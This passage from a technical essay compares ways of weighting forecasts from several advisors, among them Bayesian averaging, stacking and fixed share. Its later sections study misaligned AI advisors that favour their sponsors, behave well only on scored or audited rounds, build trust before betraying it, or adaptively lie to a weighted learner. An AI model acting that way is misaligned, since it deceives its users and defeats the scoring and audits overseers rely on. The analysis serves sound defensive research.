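where $L_{k,t}$ is advisor k's total loss after t rounds. An advisor that leads by 0.01 nats a round will have 100 times the other's weight after about 460 rounds.

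If A is slightly better, and assigns the event probability 0.11 instead of 0.1 on even rounds, Bayesian averaging has 99% of its weight on A after 100 rounds. But the best fixed mixture hardly changes, with a weight of 0.507 on A. Over those rounds the mixture loses 68.8 nats, compared with 115.6 for A and 116.3 for Bayesian averaging.

Bayesian weighting also settles on one advisor when the advisors are equally good on average. Suppose a fair coin decides each round which of A and B assigns the event probability 0.9, and the other assigns it 0.1. Each round multiplies the odds between them by 9 in one direction or the other. After 100 rounds, there is about a 92% chance that one advisor has at least 81 times the other's weight, and only luck determines which one.

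Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe what happens in the long run when outcomes are random. Bayesian averaging selects the one model closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected extra log loss from using that model's forecasts instead of the true probabilities. They separate three situations:

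- In the M-closed case, one of the models is the true one, though nobody knows which.
- In the M-complete case, the true model is not on the list. The statistician has a belief about what it is, but still uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain.
- In the M-open case, the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down.

Bayesian averaging suits the first case, where settling on one model is right. In the other two cases it still settles on one model, although a mixture may be closer to the truth than any model on the list. Orseau and colleagues point out that a Bayesian has no reason to expect a different result, since the mixtures were not among the hypotheses. For advisors such as language models or human forecasters, the M-open case seems the natural assumption.

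Yao and colleagues give another reason for caution about Bayesian averaging when the advisors are themselves Bayesian models with unknown parameters. Suppose a parameter's estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a standard deviation of 10 to 100 barely changes the model's forecasts once it has some data, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. This happens because the wider prior makes the first few forecasts much vaguer, and Bayesian averaging always counts the losses from those forecasts in full.

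### Stacking has a different objective

Stacking chooses the weights with which the mixture itself would have predicted best. For log loss, we can write the two methods' objectives side by side. In the long run, Bayesian averaging behaves like a method that maximises the first of these, whereas stacking maximises the second:

$$\sum_{k}w_k\sum_{t}\ln x_{k,t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t}\ln\sum_{k}w_k\,x_{k,t}.$$

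The first objective is an average of the advisors' separate scores. It is linear in the weights, so its maximum puts all the weight on the advisor with the best score. The second objective is the score of the averaged forecast, and its maximum can be anywhere in the simplex. Waxman and colleagues use an older result to show that the Bayesian update is exponentiated gradient with a learning rate of 1, applied to the first objective.

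David Wolpert and Leo Breiman developed stacking in the 1990s as a way of combining point forecasts under squared loss. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions and other scoring rules, including log loss. In their setting, unlike the online one, choosing the weights on the same data used to fit the models would make a model that has memorised the data look better than it is. So they score each model on how well it predicts each data point when fitted to all the others. Refitting every model once per data point would be slow, so they fit each model once and reweight the result to approximate leaving out each point.

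An online learner doesn't need this correction, because the advisors forecast before the outcome is known. Waxman and colleagues observe that stacking with weights updated every round is the same as the portfolio problem. Any algorithm that competes with the best mixture can therefore be used for stacking, including Soft-Bayes, exponentiated gradient and Online Newton Step.

### Experiments that compare the two

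Waxman and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in which the outcome depends on 15 weakly predictive inputs. In the "open" version, each of 15 regression models used a different single input, so none could be correct. In the "closed" version, the first model used one input, the second used two, and so on up to the fifteenth, which used all 15 and had the correct form. They used 1,000 data points to set up the models, then ran the weighting methods on another 5,000.

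In the open version, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on one model and predicted far worse than stacking with exponentiated gradient or Online Newton Step. Both stacking methods came very close to the best fixed weights. In the closed version, where Bayesian averaging is the ideal method, the stacking methods did nearly as well and moved most of their weight to the correct model.

A small group of neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits gave similar results. With the default settings, Bayesian averaging lost 0.932 nats per image, compared with 0.843 for the best fixed mixture. The three stacking methods lost between 0.847 and 0.860. A bad learning rate could remove the advantage, as when exponentiated gradient lost 1.012 with a learning rate of 1.

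The third test used forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns from 2015 to 2020, made by models that estimate market volatility. Scores are average log densities in nats per day, so higher is better.

| Method | 8 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | 3.04 | 3.44 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| Online Newton Step | 3.30 | 3.46 |
| Soft-Bayes | 3.30 | 3.31 |

With eight models, every stacking method beat Bayesian averaging by at least 0.2 nats a day. With a hundred, the advantage of the two best stacking methods shrank to 0.02, and Soft-Bayes fell well behind. One likely reason for the smaller advantage is that the best of a hundred randomly configured models is much better than the best of eight, so mixing has less to add. Waxman and colleagues attribute Soft-Bayes's poor result to having so many models and only about 1,000 days. Its cautious updates protect it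 against extreme gradients but also make it slow to move weight away from bad models.

The 100-model result is weak evidence for stacking because it comes from three random seeds with no measure of spread, and because Waxman and colleagues raised exponentiated gradient's learning rate tenfold for it. Still, 0.02 nats a day adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 days, more than four times the largest regret that Bayesian averaging can have against the best single model.

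### How long before the mixture pays for itself?

A learner that aims at the best mixture has to learn K − 1 weights. With the Dirichlet(1/2) version of the universal portfolio, its regret against the best mixture is at most $\frac{K-1}{2}\ln(T+1)+\ln 2$. Suppose the best mixture beats the best single advisor by Δ nats a round. The learner is then certain to be ahead of the best advisor once

$$T\Delta\ >\ \frac{K-1}{2}\ln(T+1)+\ln 2.$$

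With five advisors and Δ = 0.01, the right side is 2 ln(T + 1) + 0.69. After 500 rounds the mixture has gained 5 nats, but the bound allows a regret of 13.1 nats. The two sides are equal after roughly 1,500 rounds, at about 15.4 nats. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Advisors | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 365 | 4,950 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,540 | 20,600 |
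| 10 | 257 | 3,780 | 49,300 |
| 50 | 1,850 | 24,900 | 311,000 |

If the gain is ten times smaller, the wait is more than ten times longer, because the extra loss from aiming at the mixture keeps rising slowly. 1,500 rounds is about a year of use for someone who asks a few AI models several questions a day, and a few pages of text for a system that pools the models' predictions for every word.

Each extra advisor adds ½ ln(T + 1) to the bound. Over 1,500 rounds that is 3.7 nats, so by this guarantee an advisor is worth adding only if it improves the best mixture by at least about 0.0024 nats a round. The bound for Bayesian averaging grows much less, rising by only 0.18 nats in total when the pool goes from five advisors to six.

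These are worst-case figures, and a learner will often break even sooner. In the 100-model test, the Dirichlet(1/2) bound would allow a regret of about 0.28 nats a day. That is fourteen times the two best stacking methods' actual advantage over Bayesian averaging, so the bound alone would have given no reason to expect them to win.

### A hybrid that limits the cost

The learner doesn't have to decide in advance whether to compete with the best single advisor or the best mixture. Waxman and colleagues propose running both Bayesian averaging and a stacking method, then treating their two forecasts as advisors in a second Bayesian average.

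The proof applies the Bayesian bound twice. The outer average has two members, so it loses at most ln 2 more than either of them. The inner Bayesian average loses at most ln K more than the best advisor. The hybrid's regret against the best single advisor is therefore at most

$$\ln K+\ln 2.$$

By the same reasoning, the hybrid's regret against the best mixture is at most the stacking method's regret plus ln 2 (about 0.7 nats). So the hybrid is within 0.7 nats of the better of the two guarantees.

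With five advisors and a gain of 0.01 nats a round, the universal portfolio could be up to 8.1 nats behind the best advisor after 500 rounds, while the hybrid can never be more than 2.3 nats behind. However, the hybrid is certain to be ahead only after about 1,620 rounds, rather than about 1,540 for the universal portfolio. Like any Bayesian average, the hybrid's outer average tends to put nearly all its weight on one member, but one of its members is already a mixture of all the advisors.

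### Why equal weights are often hard to beat

The accuracy lost while learning weights helps to explain the forecast combination puzzle. James Stock and Mark Watson, who named the puzzle in 2004, compared many ways of weighting forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises their finding that the best schemes often adapted their weights little or not at all to the data.

Simple combinations have continued to do well. According to *Forecast combinations*, a simple average came third for yearly data in the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series. Another entry, the median of four simple methods, came sixth for point forecasts. In a separate study of forecasts for economic growth and unemployment, few weighting schemes did better than the simple average.

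Part of the explanation is that the possible gain is often small. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits Graham Elliott with deriving the largest improvement that ideal weights can offer over equal ones, and with showing that errors in estimating the weights can often erase that gain. For example, if two advisors' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the less accurate advisor is 0.32, which gives a mean squared error of 0.871. Equal weights give 0.910, only about 4.5% more.

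However, the learner has to estimate the best weight from past errors. If it has n independent past rounds and uses ordinary least squares, the error in its estimate adds about 0.871/n to the expected loss. The estimated weight starts to beat equal weights after about 22 rounds. With K advisors, the extra loss is about (K − 1)/n times the minimum loss, so with ten advisors and the same 4.5% to gain, the learner needs about 200 rounds, or 50 years of quarterly economic forecasts.

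Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave this explanation in 2009 for the case where equal weights are the best possible. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) restates their result that, in this case, estimated weights do worse than equal ones by roughly the average squared difference between the two combined forecasts.

Frazier and colleagues add a different explanation, that researchers may fail to notice when estimated weights do help. The loss is nearly flat around the best weights, so quite different weights can have similar losses, and random variation in the individual forecasts hides the difference. In their simulations, the best weight on one of two models was 0.25. A standard test comparing estimated weights with equal weights detected the advantage of the estimated weights less than half the time for all sample sizes below 1,000, under both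 squared loss and log loss.

They trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting each model separately and choosing the weights afterwards. If the forecaster instead fits the models and weights together, so that each model learns to complement the others, the combination does better than equal weights except in trivial cases, and the tests can detect the improvement. They report that this removed the puzzle in their analysis of S&P 500 returns. But it requires control over how the models are trained, which someone pooling other people's advisors does not have.

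The best weights can also change over time, so weights learned from past data may no longer be best. Learned weights do better when they are estimated from more data. The second-placed method in M4 estimated weights for nine forecasting models from 42 features of each series. It learned how to turn features into weights from the whole collection of series at once, which gave it far more data than any one series provides.

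Equal weights can do worse than the best single advisor, as they did in the French temperature forecasts. A learner can protect itself by adding the equal-weight average to the hybrid as a third member of the outer average. The extra loss is then at most ln 3 instead of ln 2, so the learner never finishes more than 1.1 nats behind equal weights, however the other two methods perform.

### When the best advisor changes

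When the best advisor changes, a Bayesian average that has settled on one advisor is slow to recover. Suppose one of two advisors leads by 0.05 nats a round for 1,000 rounds, and then the other leads by the same amount. The second advisor is 50 nats behind at the switch, so it needs another 1,000 rounds to regain equal weight.

The fixed-share update prevents this by returning a small share λ of the weight to all advisors equally after every round:

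$$w_{k,t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,\bar w_{k,t}+\frac{\lambda}{K},$$

where $\bar w_{k,t}$ is the weight that the ordinary Bayesian update gives. No weight can fall below λ/K. With λ = 0.001, the second advisor in the example is never more than 7.6 nats behind, so it catches up within about 150 rounds. The sharing itself costs at most about λ nats a round, or 1 nat over 1,000 rounds.

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, bound the resulting regret against the best sequence of single advisors that switches m times. The bound grows like m ln(KT) for losses such as log loss, and like √(Tm ln(KT)) for bounded losses without suitable curvature.

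Another option is to discount old evidence. Dynamic model averaging does this by raising each weight to a power slightly below 1, such as 0.99, before each Bayesian update. Evidence from 100 rounds ago then counts about a third as much as new evidence. If an advisor leads a single rival by 0.01 nats a round, its weight settles at 0.73 instead of nearly 1, because discounting eventually removes as much evidence each round as the lead adds.

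Waxman and colleagues tested these ideas on five data sets, two of them from robot arms whose inputs changed over time. The advisors were versions of one regression model, each assuming a different speed of change. In the table, Discounted Online Newton Step is a variant that gives older gradients less and less weight. The scores are average log densities, so higher is better.

| Method | Aircraft control | Simulated robot arm | Real robot arm | Housing | Computer performance |
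|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging | −0.59 | 0.77 | 0.61 | −0.84 | 0.33 |
| Dynamic averaging, power 0.99 | −0.59 | 0.79 | 0.69 | −0.81 | 0.33 |
| Dynamic averaging, power 0.9 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.80 | 0.33 |
| Best fixed mixture | −0.57 | 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| Exponentiated gradient | −0.58 | 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.81 | 0.35 |
| Online Newton Step | −0.58 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.80 | 0.34 |
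| Discounted Online Newton Step | −0.58 | 0.81 | 0.73 | −0.80 | 0.35 |

On the real robot arm, several methods beat the best fixed mixture, which was chosen in hindsight but kept the same weights throughout. Bayesian averaging with rapid forgetting scored highest, so a learner facing fast change may gain more from forgetting than from aiming at a mixture. Exponentiated gradient did worst, even in a version that Waxman and colleagues modified because the ordinary one was unstable. On the other data sets, most differences were small.

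### When the best mixture changes

Zhang and colleagues combine fixed share with Cover's algorithm. Their learner keeps a distribution over all mixtures, as the universal portfolio does, but after round t it replaces about 1/t of that distribution with the uniform distribution. Regret against a mixture that changes S times is at most of order K(S + 1) ln(KT). In effect, each change adds the regret of learning a mixture again.

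A changing best mixture can make the break-even point unreachable. Suppose the best mixture of five advisors gains 0.01 nats a round over the best single advisor but changes every 1,000 rounds, for a gain of 10 nats per stretch. Even a learner that knew when to restart would have a regret bound of 14.5 nats per stretch, so the bound would not guarantee that it beats the best advisor, however long the series.

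Counting changes is a poor measure when the mixture drifts a little every round. The usual alternative is the path length, the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights from each round to the next. It is zero for a fixed mixture, and moving a weight of 0.1 from one advisor to another adds 0.2, whether the move happens at once or over 100 rounds.

For squared loss with bounded predictions, curvature still helps when the comparator drifts, and regret can grow like $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$, where P is the path length. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is not possible for log loss in general. For any algorithm, there are forecasts and outcomes on which regret is at least of order

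$$\sqrt{K\,T\,P},$$

as long as this is below T and above the K ln T that a fixed comparator already costs. The growth with T and P is the same as for a loss with no curvature at all. Their algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of this growth, though with a larger dependence on K.

The proof uses a hard case in which only one advisor gives the outcome any probability in each round. One advisor is right nearly all the time. Within a block of rounds, each of the others is either right very occasionally or never right, and which ones are useful changes from block to block. If there are M blocks, an occasionally useful advisor should get a weight of only about M/T. But a learner that gives it almost no weight has a huge loss when only that advisor is right. Finding the useful advisors again adds about K nats of loss per block, or KM in total.

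Small changes in the comparator are enough to cause this. If up to K weights of size M/T change at each of M block boundaries, the path length is about KM²/T. With 10 advisors, 10,000 rounds and 100 blocks, the path length is about 10 and the regret is about 1,000 nats, ignoring constant factors.

The difficulty comes from weights close to zero, where a tiny change in weight can cause a large change in log loss. Zhang and colleagues show that when the comparator always keeps some minimum weight on every advisor, their algorithm recovers the slower $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$ growth, multiplied by a factor that rises as the minimum weight falls. For a fixed path length, going from 10,000 rounds to a million then multiplies the bound by about 4.6 instead of 10. A drifting mixture is therefore easier to follow when every advisor contributes regularly than when some are rarely useful.

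## Does mixing dilute or amplify a subtly misaligned advisor?

A misaligned advisor gives advice that serves an aim other than the user's on at least some rounds. It could be a language model that favours its maker's products, or one that gives good advice until people rely on it. If such an advisor has a small fixed weight, pooling dilutes its influence. But a learner that updates its weights can increase the advisor's influence, because the updates use only the losses it measures.

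### How much harm a small weight allows

In a linear pool, an advisor moves the forecast in proportion to its weight. Suppose every advisor believes an event has a probability of 0.7, but the misaligned one reports 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, it moves the pooled forecast from 0.7 to 0.65. If its distortion d is unrelated to the pool's own errors, an advisor with weight w adds w²d² to the average squared loss, which is 0.0025 here. If the learner followed the misaligned advisor alone, average squared loss would rise by 0.25.

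Log loss has a similar limit. Let r be the probability that the other advisors give to the outcome when their weights are rescaled to sum to one. The full pool gives the outcome a probability of at least (1 − w)r, even if the misaligned advisor gives it zero, so

$$\text{pool's loss}\ \le\ -\ln r-\ln(1-w).$$

The last term is the most that the misaligned advisor can add in one round. It is 0.105 nats for a weight of 0.1, 0.693 nats for a weight of 0.5, and 4.6 nats for a weight of 0.99.

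If the misaligned advisor's weight stays at 0.1, the extra loss can reach 105 nats over 1,000 rounds. Bayesian averaging limits the loss much more because it lowers the weight of an advisor that forecasts badly. It gives the whole series at least 1 − w times the probability that the other advisors would have given it without the misaligned one, where w is the misaligned advisor's starting weight. An advisor that starts at 0.1 can therefore add at most 0.105 nats of loss, however long the series. The limit is looser for the universal portfolio with the Dirichlet(1/2) prior, whose regret bound over 1,000 rounds rises by about 3.5 nats for each extra advisor. These limits hold whatever the advisor does, as long as the learner scores every round.

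*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found a related pattern in systems that recommend products based on other people's ratings. Vendors could easily manipulate the common methods that rely on the users most similar to the customer, but linear methods were relatively robust.

### Small risks add up

Dilution gives less protection when the learner draws one advisor's answer at random. Suppose a misaligned advisor has a weight of 0.1 and gives a harmful answer to 1% of queries, while the others never do. The learner then gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of queries. Over 1,000 independent queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

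The pool still reduces the expected number of harmful answers from ten to one. That is a large improvement if each harmful answer does limited damage, but not if a single one would be a disaster. To bring the chance of at least one harmful answer over 1,000 queries down to 1%, the advisor's weight would have to fall to 0.001. Consensus sampling instead tries to reduce the risk by declining to answer when too few models agree.

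The 63% figure depends on the queries being independent. If all the harmful answers concern one topic, most users may never see any and a few may see many, though the average is still one per 1,000 queries.

It also matters whether the learner draws an advisor once per answer or once per step. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of picking the misaligned advisor, which would put a flaw in any line of code it wrote. For a 20-line answer, drawing one advisor for the whole answer produces a flaw 10% of the time, while drawing again for every line produces at least one flaw 88% of the time. Separate draws reduce the risk when the harm requires several steps together. If a harmful plan has three steps that only the misaligned advisor would write, separate draws produce all three 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a single draw.

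### Biases that cancel

Mixing advisors with opposite biases can reduce the misalignment, and the right weights remove it entirely. If two advisors overvalue a house by $6,000 and one undervalues it by $6,000, an equal-weight average is still $2,000 too high. Weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 would remove the remaining bias, but the learner needs to see some sale prices to find those weights. If the third advisor is unbiased instead, the equal-weight average is $4,000 too high, and the best mixture gives the other two no weight.

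*Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives an example in which a doctor consults several AI models, each of which recommends good treatments but also favours its own sponsor's drugs. Suppose three drugs have true benefits of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and each drug's maker sponsors one model, which adds 0.3 to that drug's score. Each model on its own recommends its sponsor's drug. The three models' average scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, which rank the drugs correctly. But if the first drug's maker doesn't sponsor a model, the other two models' average scores are 0.6, 0.65 and 0.55, and the doctor chooses the second drug.

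When every maker sponsors a model, the example satisfies the paper's convex-hull condition. If $U_i(a,y)$ is model i's utility when the user takes action a and the state of the world is y, and $u(a,y)$ is the user's, the condition requires weights $w_i$ and a constant c such that

$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }a\text{ and }y.$$

In the drug example, c is −0.1 and ε is zero. If this condition holds and a perfectly aligned model could tell the user the best action, the user's utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε lower than it would be with that model. When ε is 0.05, the user loses at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

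The proof starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, no model can raise its own utility by switching to what a perfectly aligned model would do. Each model's utility is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as in the aligned outcome, and the same holds for any weighted average of the models' utilities. Since the user's utility is close to one such average, the user can't be much worse off in equilibrium than in the aligned outcome. This is a result about strategic equilibrium, not regret, and it doesn't cover what happens before the models reach an equilibrium.

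The paper also tested whether the condition is plausible, using 100 versions of a prompt that asked a language model to rate films. The best mixture had about 71% lower mean squared error against average human ratings than the best single version. The equal-weight average did worse than the best single version, so the advisors' biases did not simply cancel. These biases came from rewording a prompt, which may be a poor model of advisors with conflicting aims.

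The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that, in simulations, competition did not always help when the condition failed. A related paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, considers many users with different preferences. Under a weak version of the condition, every user does well if providers can tailor their models to each user. If each provider must offer everyone the same anonymous model, the models give uninformative advice in some equilibria.

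### When the scores miss the harm

The learner weights advisors by their measured loss, so an advisor that is accurate on the rounds the learner checks gains influence even if it is harmful on the rest. For example, suppose the learner can score 95% of rounds. An honest advisor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the actual outcome on every round, while a misaligned one assigns it 0.82 on the scored rounds and 0.1 on the others.

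Over all rounds, the honest advisor has an average loss of 0.223 nats and the misaligned one 0.304. On the scored rounds alone, the misaligned advisor has a slightly lower loss, so Bayesian averaging raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.993 after 200 scored rounds. This raises the pool's loss on an unscored round from 0.80 to 2.25 nats.

Competing with the best mixture doesn't help here, because the misaligned advisor has the better forecast on every scored round and the best mixture on the record therefore puts all its weight on that advisor. A learner with no measured regret would lose 0.081 nats more per round than the honest advisor, or 81 nats over 1,000 rounds.

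Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, relate measured regret to true regret. They consider losses between 0 and 1 and a learner whose loss is the weighted average of the advisors' losses. On each round, take the largest difference between any advisor's measured loss and its true loss, and let C be the total over all rounds. Then

$$\text{true regret}\ \le\ \text{measured regret}+2C.$$

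The factor of 2 arises because measurement errors can make the learner look better than it is and the comparator look worse. The same argument works for the best mixture if C is based on the largest error for any mixture. If 5% of 1,000 rounds are unscored, C can be as large as 50, and the bound allows the true regret to exceed the measured regret by 100.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose one advisor always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, but someone hides the difference for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess which is better, so it loses C/2 on average over those rounds. Amir and colleagues also prove that when true losses are random and one advisor is better on average, a suitable algorithm's regret is at most of order C plus a constant that doesn't grow with time. The algorithm doesn't need to know C. Tampering that stops therefore does limited damage, but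 if a fixed share of rounds is always unscored, C grows with the number of rounds.

Other online guarantees have the same weakness. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) points out that a method for adjusting prediction ranges needs exact feedback on whether each range contained the true value, and that false feedback can severely degrade its coverage.

### Trust followed by betrayal

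An advisor can also behave well until it has a large weight and then behave badly. Economists have long recognised that an agent in a repeated game may profit from building a false reputation, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

The universal portfolio makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose exactly one of advisors A and B is right each round, giving the outcome a probability of 1 while the other gives it 0. With a uniform prior, if A has been right $n_A$ times in t rounds, its weight is

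$$\frac{n_A+1}{t+2}.$$

After 98 good rounds, A has a weight of 0.99. If A then turns bad, the learner gives the next outcome a probability of 0.01 and loses 4.6 nats. After ten bad rounds A still has a weight of 0.9, and it takes 98 bad rounds to bring it back to 0.5.

Over those 98 bad rounds, the learner loses about 134 nats, almost twice what equal weights would lose. But its regret over all 196 rounds is only 2.4 nats, because the best fixed mixture for the whole series has equal weights and loses 136 nats. The learner's small losses in the good rounds offset its large losses later. The guarantee holds, but it counts all rounds equally, so it offers little protection against an advisor that waits to give bad advice until the decisions that matter most.

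A learner that forgets past performance faster ends the betrayal sooner. Suppose good forecasts give the actual outcome a probability of 0.9, bad ones give it 0.1, and the learner uses the fixed-share update with 1% of the weight shared equally after every round. Even after a long run of good forecasts, A loses its majority after three bad rounds, and the learner loses 5.2 nats over those rounds. But A can then regain its majority with three good rounds, so it can repeat the betrayal often.

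### A malicious advisor that plans ahead

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies an advisor that knows every outcome in advance and tries to maximise the learner's loss. A second, honest advisor is right with probability μ on each round. The learner takes a weighted average of their yes/no predictions, and its loss is the absolute difference between that average and the outcome. It updates the weights by a rule called multiplicative weights, which multiplies an advisor's weight by a fixed factor ε, between 0 and 1, each time that advisor is wrong.

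If the malicious advisor has to choose all its predictions before the first round, lying every time is close to the best plan. But the learner soon ignores an advisor that always lies, so with ε = 0.5 and equal starting weights, the advisor can add only about 1.3 to the learner's total loss, however long the series.

An adaptive advisor can do more damage. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, give a simple strategy. Suppose the honest advisor is right 80% of the time and ε = 0.5:

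1. When the malicious advisor's weight is 1/2, it lies. If the honest advisor is right, the learner loses 1/2 and the malicious advisor's weight falls to 1/3. If the honest advisor is also wrong, the learner loses 1 and the weights stay the same.
2. When its weight is 1/3, it tells the truth. Its weight returns to 1/2 the next time the honest advisor makes a mistake.

In the long run, the malicious advisor lies on 20% of rounds and tells the truth on the rest. The learner's average loss is 0.227, compared with 0.2 for following the honest advisor alone. After about 34 rounds, this strategy has done more damage than constant lying would have, and the damage keeps growing.

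With a harsher penalty for mistakes (ε = 0.1), the average loss rises to 0.265, because the malicious advisor's weight recovers as sharply as it falls. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here.

Bayraktar and colleagues recommend shrinking the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t. A standard regret bound then keeps the learner's total loss over 10,000 rounds within 118 of the honest advisor's, while the simple strategy adds about 267 at the fixed rate of ε = 0.5. However, that bound applies to a learner that recomputes its weights from the advisors' total losses at the current rate. The paper's formula instead applies each round's rate only to that round's loss, so early rounds count more than later ones.

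A patient advisor can exploit that difference. Suppose it tells the truth for 10,000 rounds and then starts lying. If the learner recomputes its weights from total losses, the advisor loses its majority after about 2,500 lies, and the learner's average loss up to that point is about 0.2. With the printed formula, the advisor keeps its majority for about 5,600 lies, and the average loss is about 0.36. Amir and colleagues report a similar difference when someone tampers with the scores. The extra regret is of order C if the learner uses total losses, but can reach C/Δ with the other update, where Δ is the gap in average loss between the best two advisors. If that gap is 0.05, the extra regret can be 20 times larger.

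These results apply to absolute loss. Etesami and colleagues cite earlier work showing that under log loss, even an adaptive advisor does best by lying every time, because the damage from each lie outweighs the lost credibility. All these proofs assume that the malicious advisor knows the outcomes, but few real advisors would, and that includes the deceptive agents in experiments with language models.

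### Making advisors earn their influence

The influence limiter directly limits betrayal. Resnick and Sami, who summarised their work on it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), wanted to stop people from manipulating recommendations with fake accounts. Whenever a rater changes a prediction and the user later rates the item, the algorithm records whether the change made the prediction better or worse. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the rater can do no more damage than its net contribution so far plus a small allowance, c/n.

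No rater can therefore do more than c/n of net damage, and an attacker with n fake accounts can do no more than c in total. With c = 1 and n = 100, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. A rater that has reduced the total error by 5 can later add 5.01, so it can still turn harmful, but it can do little more than undo its earlier help. However, if the later harm matters more than the score reflects, the real damage can exceed the earlier benefit.

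The limits also make the system ignore useful advice from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the system loses at most order ln(n/c) of information from each honest rater, and that any equally robust system must lose about that much in the worst case. With c = 1, ln(n/c) is 4.6 for 100 fake accounts and 9.2 for 10,000. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no system can be both robust and useful. Someone pooling a few known AI models can avoid this problem by controlling which advisors may join.

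Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a harder problem, in which users in a large community must decide whether to deal with each other and rarely meet the same person twice. If each user has about k interactions with payoffs between −ρ and ρ, his protocol limits the total loss to order $\rho k^{2/3}$ per dishonest user. No protocol can reduce it below order $\rho\sqrt k$, because honest users must suffer some losses before they have enough evidence to identify a dishonest one. For k = 1,000 and ρ = 1, these bounds are about 100 and 32, ignoring constants. He notes that defences like the influence limiter give stronger guarantees but require repeated feedback about the same source. A learner with a fixed set of AI advisors usually has this feedback if it can score them.

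### Close decisions

A small change in a forecast can have a large effect when it changes a decision. Suppose a company signs a contract if the pooled probability of success is above 0.5. The honest advisors have a combined weight of 0.9 and an average forecast of 0.48. The misaligned advisor has the remaining weight of 0.1 and forecasts 0.9. The pooled forecast is 0.522, so the company signs.

With a weight of 0.1, the misaligned advisor can determine the decision whenever the honest average is between 0.444 and 0.556. If honest averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this range covers 11% of decisions.

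The company may lose little from each of these decisions. Suppose it gains $100 if a contract succeeds and loses $100 if it fails, and the honest average is the true probability of success. If the company signs when the honest average is 0.444, it loses about $11 in expectation, and it loses less when the honest average is closer to 0.5. But the misaligned advisor's sponsor could win every close contract, so the sponsor might gain far more than the company loses.

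The threshold also determines which decisions the advisor can change. Suppose a system acts only if the pooled probability that an action is safe exceeds 0.95. An advisor with a weight of 0.1 can get an unsafe action approved only if the honest average is above 0.944, but it can block any action by reporting a probability of zero. A strict threshold therefore suits cases where wrongly approving an action would do much more damage than wrongly rejecting one.

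### What else a regret bound leaves out

Most bounds other than those for log loss assume a limited range of losses. Suppose a misaligned advisor causes a loss of 1,000 on one round in 10,000, while ordinary losses are between 0 and 1. These rare losses average 0.1 per round, but if the learner caps each recorded loss at 1, they add only 0.0001 per round to the advisor's record.

The learner could instead allow for losses of up to 1,000, but the bound grows with the range of possible losses. For exponential weights with two advisors and 10,000 rounds, the bound for a linear loss rises from 59 to about 59,000. That is enough for 59 events that each lose 1,000, when the learner should expect only one. There is also a 90% chance that no such event occurs in the first 1,000 rounds, and the record contains no sign of the danger until one does.

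Regret also treats outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't count harm from advice that changes later outcomes. Suppose maintaining a machine costs $1,000 a month. A misaligned advisor recommends skipping maintenance, which saves money for a year, but then the machine wears out and costs an extra $5,000 a month whatever the owner does. An owner who follows this advice pays an extra $60,000 in the second year.

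The regret calculation uses the same worn-out machine even for an advisor that always recommends maintenance. That advisor's loss is $12,000 in the first year and $72,000 in the second, a total of $84,000. The owner lost $60,000, so the owner's regret is −$24,000. But maintaining the machine from the start would actually have cost only $24,000, which is $36,000 less than the owner lost.

The influence limiter has a related weakness because it counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction. Resnick and Sami point out that an attacker can often work out how a rating will affect later predictions, and they leave protection against such attacks to future work.

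### Can audits and better losses close the gaps?

The learner could measure more of what matters. Audits can work well when harm is hidden but detectable. In the example where the learner scores 95% of rounds, the misaligned advisor gains 0.025 nats relative to the honest advisor on each scored round and loses 2.08 nats on each unscored round. If the learner audits a random 23% of the unscored rounds, just over 1% of all rounds, the honest advisor starts to score better across the scored and audited rounds combined.

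The learner can do even fewer audits if it gives each one more weight. It could audit 10% of the unscored rounds and count each audited loss ten times, which makes the average measured loss correct. This widens the range of the measured losses, so the learner needs more rounds to be confident.

But audits find harm only after it has happened. If the learner audits a random 5% of answers, it will miss an average of 19 harmful answers before it catches one, however often they occur. That may be acceptable for poor product recommendations, but not for advice that could cause a disaster. And if an advisor can tell which answers the learner will audit, it can behave well on those and the audits will find nothing.

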